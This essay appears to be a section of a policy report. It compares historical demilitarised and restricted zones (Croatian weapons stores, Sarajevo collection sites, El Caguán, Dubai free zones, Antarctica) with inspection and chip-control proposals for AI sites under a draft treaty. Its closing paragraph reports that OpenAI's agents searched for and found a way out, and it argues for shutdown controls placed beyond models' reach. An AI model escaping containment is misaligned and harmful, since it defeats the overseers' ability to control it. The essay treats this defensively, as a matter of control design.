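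The commanders who opposed air attacks had serious reasons. Their soldiers were scattered and easy to take hostage, and about 2.7 million people in Bosnia depended on UN aid. One commander said that whenever he called in NATO, movement across Serb territory stopped and people died. Clouds, mountains and Serb anti-aircraft missiles also made it hard to hit tanks from the air.

These were good arguments against fighting with the force the UN had in 1995, but they are weaker as a defence of the policy, because the Council had known since June 1993 how many troops its commanders wanted. Threats of force had also worked at times around Sarajevo and Goražde. After a shell killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market in August 1995, NATO began a sustained bombing campaign, supported by UN artillery. Serb forces pulled their heavy weapons back from the city within weeks. Bombing alone does not explain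 the withdrawal, because by then the UN had moved many of its exposed soldiers out of reach, and Croatian and Bosnian offensives had weakened the Serb army.

NIOD was equally critical of the decision to send Dutch soldiers, calling their task "an ill-conceived and virtually impossible peace mission" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2002). The Dutch government resigned within a week of the study's publication.

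Annan concluded that a protected area must either be demilitarised with the agreement of both sides or have a credible military defence. Srebrenica had a demilitarisation agreement that neither side fully carried out, and a UN force too weak to defend it. Yet the victims had been led to believe the UN would keep them safe, as Annan acknowledged on the fifth anniversary of the town's fall (United Nations, 2000).

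That belief mattered because some people might have been able to leave. In the spring of 1993 UNHCR trucks took 8,000 to 9,000 people from Srebrenica to Tuzla. So many tried to climb aboard that several died in the crush. The Bosnian government opposed the evacuations because they helped empty the town of Bosniacs, as the Serb leaders wanted. The evacuations ended that April. President Alija Izetbegović later told the UN that restricting them had been a mistake.

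## Which other restricted zones held, and which failed?

The UN began locking up weapons in Croatia a year before it declared Srebrenica a safe area. The stores had locks and guards, but the weapons' owners emptied most of the stores within days of the first serious attack.

### Two locks in Croatia

Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991. Its Serb minority, backed by the Yugoslav army, soon held almost a third of the country. Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state, negotiated a plan under which the Yugoslav army would leave and UN soldiers would protect the Serb-held areas. In return, the local Serb forces would disarm.

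Tanks, artillery and mortars went into stores with two locks. The UN controlled one lock and a local authority controlled the other, according to the United Nations' *Managing Arms in Peace Processes*, a study of the mission. The weapons stayed in working order and still belonged to the side that had handed them in.

The other controls had gaps. The UN was supposed to control the protected areas' international borders, but the local Serb authorities refused to allow checkpoints there because they claimed to be a sovereign state. New police and militia units carried automatic rifles, although the plan allowed police only sidearms. The two sides also disagreed about the plan's purpose. Croatia expected the UN to return the land, while the local Serbs expected protection as they built their own state.

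On 22 January 1993 the Croatian army attacked through the UN lines. Serb forces broke into the stores, about 200 in all, and took back their heavy weapons. The second lock had let the UN stop them from quietly removing a tank or two, but it could not stop them once they no longer cared who noticed.

Three days later the Security Council demanded that Croatia withdraw and that the Serbs return the weapons. Each side insisted that the other go first, according to the United Nations (1996). Croatia's president, Franjo Tudjman, also wanted the Serb militias disbanded, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard (1993)). On 6 April, Croatian and Serb representatives signed an agreement covering both of the Council's demands. The agreement called for 2,000 more UN troops as monitors, but they did not arrive, and the fighting went on.

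In a later break-in one March, Serb forces took 20 tanks, five cannons and three armoured vehicles from UN stores in eastern Croatia, according to the Croatian news agency Hina. A UN spokesman said the Serbs needed the weapons for a three-day exercise and would return them.

Sector West, one of the four UN sectors, did better. Croatian and Serb troops had both withdrawn from it by July 1992, and the Serbs there did not raid the stores in January 1993. The United Nations study largely credits the sector's commander, who made a show of force and was determined to protect people on both sides of the line.

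That protection ended in May 1995, when the Croatian army attacked Sector West and took the town of Okučani on the second day. The more than 2,000 UN soldiers there did not resist. Their strongest unit, a Canadian battalion with anti-tank missiles, had moved elsewhere, and nobody had replaced it. European monitors had described an attack of this kind more than two years earlier.

The study argues that two capable battalions could have held the main road long enough to make the attack much more damaging to the attackers. Nobody can know whether they would have, but the UN had plenty of warning and chose not to prepare. The Serbs in the sector where disarmament had gone furthest lost their territory in about two days.

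### Two thefts near Sarajevo

In February 1994 a mortar round killed at least 68 people in a Sarajevo market. NATO gave both armies ten days to move their heavy weapons at least 20 kilometres from the city centre or put them under UN control. It threatened to bomb any that remained. Many of the Serb guns went to collection sites guarded by UN soldiers. These sites often had few guards and were on Serb-held land.

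Early on 5 August that year, Bosnian Serb soldiers took a tank and three armoured vehicles from the site at Ilidža, a suburb of Sarajevo. Within hours, the UN's chief of staff demanded them back and a spokesman said that air strikes were possible, according to Hina. NATO aircraft hit a Serb armoured vehicle the same day, and the Serb army returned what it had taken.

In May 1995 the Serb army again took weapons from the UN's collection sites. The UN commander set a deadline for their return, and NATO bombed an ammunition depot when the deadline passed. The Serb army responded by taking hostages en masse, shortly before the fall of Srebrenica, and chained some of them to likely targets. The UN did not get the weapons back, and in June it abandoned its last collection sites on Serb-held land.

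The stores were no weaker in 1995 than in 1994, and the UN noticed both thefts quickly. A limited strike was enough to recover four vehicles in 1994, but the same threat failed in 1995, largely because the UN had left its guards where the Serb army could reach them.

### El Caguán

The United Nations study concludes that disarmament needs an agreement between the parties and an outside force that can credibly enforce it. In southern Colombia, the government and the country's largest rebel group, the FARC, had only a loose agreement and no outside force.

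In November 1998, Colombian President Andrés Pastrana withdrew soldiers and police from five municipalities around San Vicente del Caguán for peace talks with the FARC. The area was about the size of Switzerland and had roughly 100,000 residents. The FARC kept its weapons. When the government asked for an international commission to verify what went on inside, the FARC refused, and the talks stopped for months in 1999. They restarted after the government dropped the demand.

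The FARC used the zone to train fighters, hold kidnap victims and profit from the cocaine trade. In August 2001 police at Bogotá airport arrested three Irishmen who had just left the zone, and prosecutors accused them of teaching the FARC to make bombs. A judge acquitted them of that charge, but a higher court convicted them. An inspector at the zone's edge could at least have questioned them about their visit.

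Pastrana set up the zone for only 90 days at a time. Each deadline gave him, in theory, a chance to demand inspections, but he kept renewing the zone because letting it lapse would have ended the talks on which he had staked his presidency. In October 2001 he tightened controls around the outside, with military flights overhead and restrictions on foreigners. The FARC then refused to negotiate until he lifted them.

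On 20 February 2002 FARC members hijacked an airliner and kidnapped a senator on board. Pastrana ended the talks that evening, and the air force began bombing the zone within hours. The army soon retook the towns, but the fighters had dispersed into the countryside, and the war lasted another 14 years.

Both sides had used the time to prepare for more fighting, and neither depended on the zone lasting. The FARC had a refuge, and the government was rebuilding its army with American money.

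The Colombian government and the FARC did much better in 2017. Under their peace agreement, about 7,000 FARC members gathered in 26 small zones and camps, each surrounded by a one-kilometre strip that neither side's armed men could enter. Unarmed UN observers monitored the zones with government and FARC representatives, and the UN collected almost 9,000 weapons. Better verification helped, but by then the FARC had also suffered years of defeats and had a political party to build, so it is hard to say how well the observers would have done in 1999.

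### Centrifuge parts through Dubai

Free trade zones are meant to let goods pass with little delay. Companies can import goods, store or repack them, and send them abroad without paying duty. Customs officers therefore have the most reason to look for goods being smuggled into the local market.

That suited Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and secretly sold its technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Enrichment uses centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce uranium for a bomb. His associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, ordered centrifuge parts for Libya from a factory in Malaysia. The factory said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. It sent them to a Dubai trading company in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003.

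Each set of papers was plausible by itself. The Malaysian exporter had a customer in Dubai, and the Dubai trader had machine parts to send on. An officer at the gate could have opened a crate and found what the label described. To see the problem, he would have needed to know who the final customer was and what the parts did once assembled. The Emirates had no general export-control law requiring anyone to find out.

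American and British intelligence agencies discovered the trafficking by infiltrating the network. They followed a shipment from Dubai on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had it diverted to Italy in October 2003. Inspectors there unloaded five containers of centrifuge parts. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. Another container of parts still reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

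The Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007, a few months after the US Commerce Department proposed tighter licensing for countries through which sensitive goods were leaking. American trade pressure evidently can change Emirati rules, though the law came about four years after the seizure.

### Antarctica

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Soldiers may still go there to support scientific work.

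Any of the 29 consultative parties, the countries with a vote, may send observers to any station at any time. The observers can inspect all buildings and equipment, and any ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. They remain under their own country's jurisdiction, so a host can't arrest them for what they find. Countries must also announce their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance.

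Inspections under the Antarctic Treaty began in 1963, and American observers visited Soviet stations the next year. Inspectors have reported no serious breach of the treaty's ban on military bases. Argentina and Britain, which claim overlapping parts of Antarctica, went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 but did not fight in the treaty area.

Governments have mostly obeyed the Antarctic Treaty because a base in Antarctica would be of little military use, and because the treaty froze territorial claims without requiring any country to give them up. The treaty has no penalties for cheating, and inspections are too rare to fully explain this compliance. Travel is expensive, so observers favour stations that are easy to reach.

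Satellite ground stations are harder to monitor, because a dish that downloads weather data can also serve an army, and a visiting observer can't see everyone who receives the data.

### Do demilitarised zones make peace last?

Anyone can pick a few zones to support almost any conclusion. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, instead studied wars between states that ended between 1946 and 1997 to find out whether the content of a ceasefire agreement affected how long the peace lasted.

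Her method, hazard analysis, estimates the risk that a war will restart at a given time if peace has lasted until then. Small changes in that risk add up. For illustration, suppose a peace has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year:

chance of lasting ten years = 0.9^10 = 35%

If a demilitarised zone halved the yearly risk:

chance of lasting ten years = 0.95^10 = 60%

In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna found that stronger agreements went with longer peace, even after she controlled for other influences, including how decisive the victory was, how damaging the war had been and how strong each side was. She used these controls because enemies who already want peace might sign stronger agreements, and the agreements themselves might then have no effect. Demilitarised zones were among the measures that made a difference, along with peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for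 disputes.

In a later book, *Peace Time*, Fortna adds that states usually put more effort into peacekeeping measures when peace is hardest to maintain. If so, a simple comparison would make the measures look less effective than they are, just as hospitals look dangerous if you ignore that their patients were already ill.

A buffer zone has to separate the two sides. Good Authority, a political science website, argued that the "buffer zones" in a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas would not do this, because Israeli troops were to occupy them.

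Fortna's evidence has limits. Governments chose where to create the zones, and no researcher can fully measure how badly leaders wanted peace. The sample contains only a few dozen ceasefires, some between the same enemies. It also excludes civil wars, so it provides little direct evidence about Colombia. She measured whether war resumed, not whether anyone broke the zone's rules.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that monitoring and penalties can help, but argue that peace also depends on whether the terms match what each side thinks it could win by fighting. They found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were more likely to break down. Their evidence on the effect of strong agreements was mixed.

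Croatia fits the argument well. It accepted the Vance plan when its army was weak, then built a much stronger one and took the land back. Better locks would not have changed what Croatia could gain by attacking. A country that signed an AI treaty while it was behind could also change its mind after catching up.

### How far do these cases apply to AI sites?

| Zone | What did it restrict? | Who checked? | Who could enforce the rules? | Did the parties want it to last? | Outcome |
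|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian weapons stores, 1992–93 | Heavy weapons | The UN and local authorities, with a lock each | UN soldiers, who could use force only in self-defence | No; Croatia wanted the land and the Serbs wanted a state | Serb forces emptied most stores after Croatia attacked |
| Sarajevo collection sites, 1994–95 | Heavy weapons near the city | UN soldiers | NATO aircraft, with UN consent | The Bosnian Serb army did not | A strike recovered weapons in 1994; hostage-taking defeated the threat in 1995 |
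| El Caguán, 1998–2002 | Government troops and police | Almost nobody | The Colombian army, by ending the zone | Only while it was useful | The FARC used it as a refuge, and the talks collapsed |
| FARC zones, 2017 | Weapons and armed men | The UN, the government and the FARC | The government, mainly by withholding the benefits of peace | Yes, long enough to disarm | The UN collected almost 9,000 weapons |
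| Dubai's free zones, before 2007 | Mainly untaxed goods | Customs officers | The Emirates, which had no general export-control law | Yes, for trade | Khan's network used them until spies exposed it |
| Antarctica, since 1961 | Military activity | Any consultative party | Nobody in particular | Yes | No serious breach of the ban on bases reported |

The weapons stores are the closest match for a proposal in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would require owners to switch off chips that inspectors could not monitor well enough. Like the Serb tanks, the chips would stay in working order on their owner's territory. Inspectors would know within minutes if someone broke the seals, but in Croatia 74 days passed between the break-ins and a signed promise to return the weapons. In 74 days, 100,000 H100s running at the draft's assumed speed could finish six training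 runs of 10^26 operations each.

The treaty could delay a large training run by having inspectors store the chips' connecting cables and switches in another country. The owner would then have to find replacements before starting the run.

Gates need enough staff to be worth having. In December 1992, UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali estimated that watching Bosnia's 123 border crossings day and night would take about 10,000 more troops, or about 81 per crossing. According to the United Nations, he warned that a symbolic presence at selected crossings would only damage the UN's credibility. A compact AI campus with one gate is much easier to staff, but it can still fail as Dubai did if guards inspect the contents of a crate without anyone checking who will use them.

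Fear of retaliation could weaken enforcement at AI sites, as it did in Bosnia. The UN hesitated to use force because its soldiers were within reach of the Serb army. The United States will have billions of dollars' worth of American equipment in Abu Dhabi, and the risk of losing it could make Washington hesitate even if no Americans are taken hostage. G42's approval expires in April 2027 unless BIS acts, which seems to put BIS in a strong position, but Pastrana also set deadlines for the FARC's zone in Colombia and repeatedly extended them.

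The comparison is much weaker for model weights, because a thief could return a stolen drive and keep copies of what was on it. After the theft at Ilidža, the Serb army could return the tank, and the UN could see that it was back.

Remote users have no counterpart in these cases either. The FARC had to be in El Caguán to train there, and Khan's parts had to pass through a port. The nearest parallel is the satellite dish in Antarctica, where an observer can walk through the whole station and still not know whom the dish serves. Inspectors with free access to every building at an AI site would learn equally little about who uses it unless they could also see the customer records and network logs.

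Governments also want what an AI site produces far more than they ever wanted a base in Antarctica, so the success of the Antarctic inspection rules is weak evidence that a government would give up something it badly wanted. The rules could still be a good model for an AI treaty.

Finally, a safe area protects the people inside from the army outside, but an AI site may have to protect its models from thieves and also protect everyone else from the models. The Croatian stores also held dangerous equipment, such as tanks, but none of it could try to get out on its own. OpenAI's agents looked for a way out and found one, so the controls that cut off a site's network or power must be somewhere its models can't reach.
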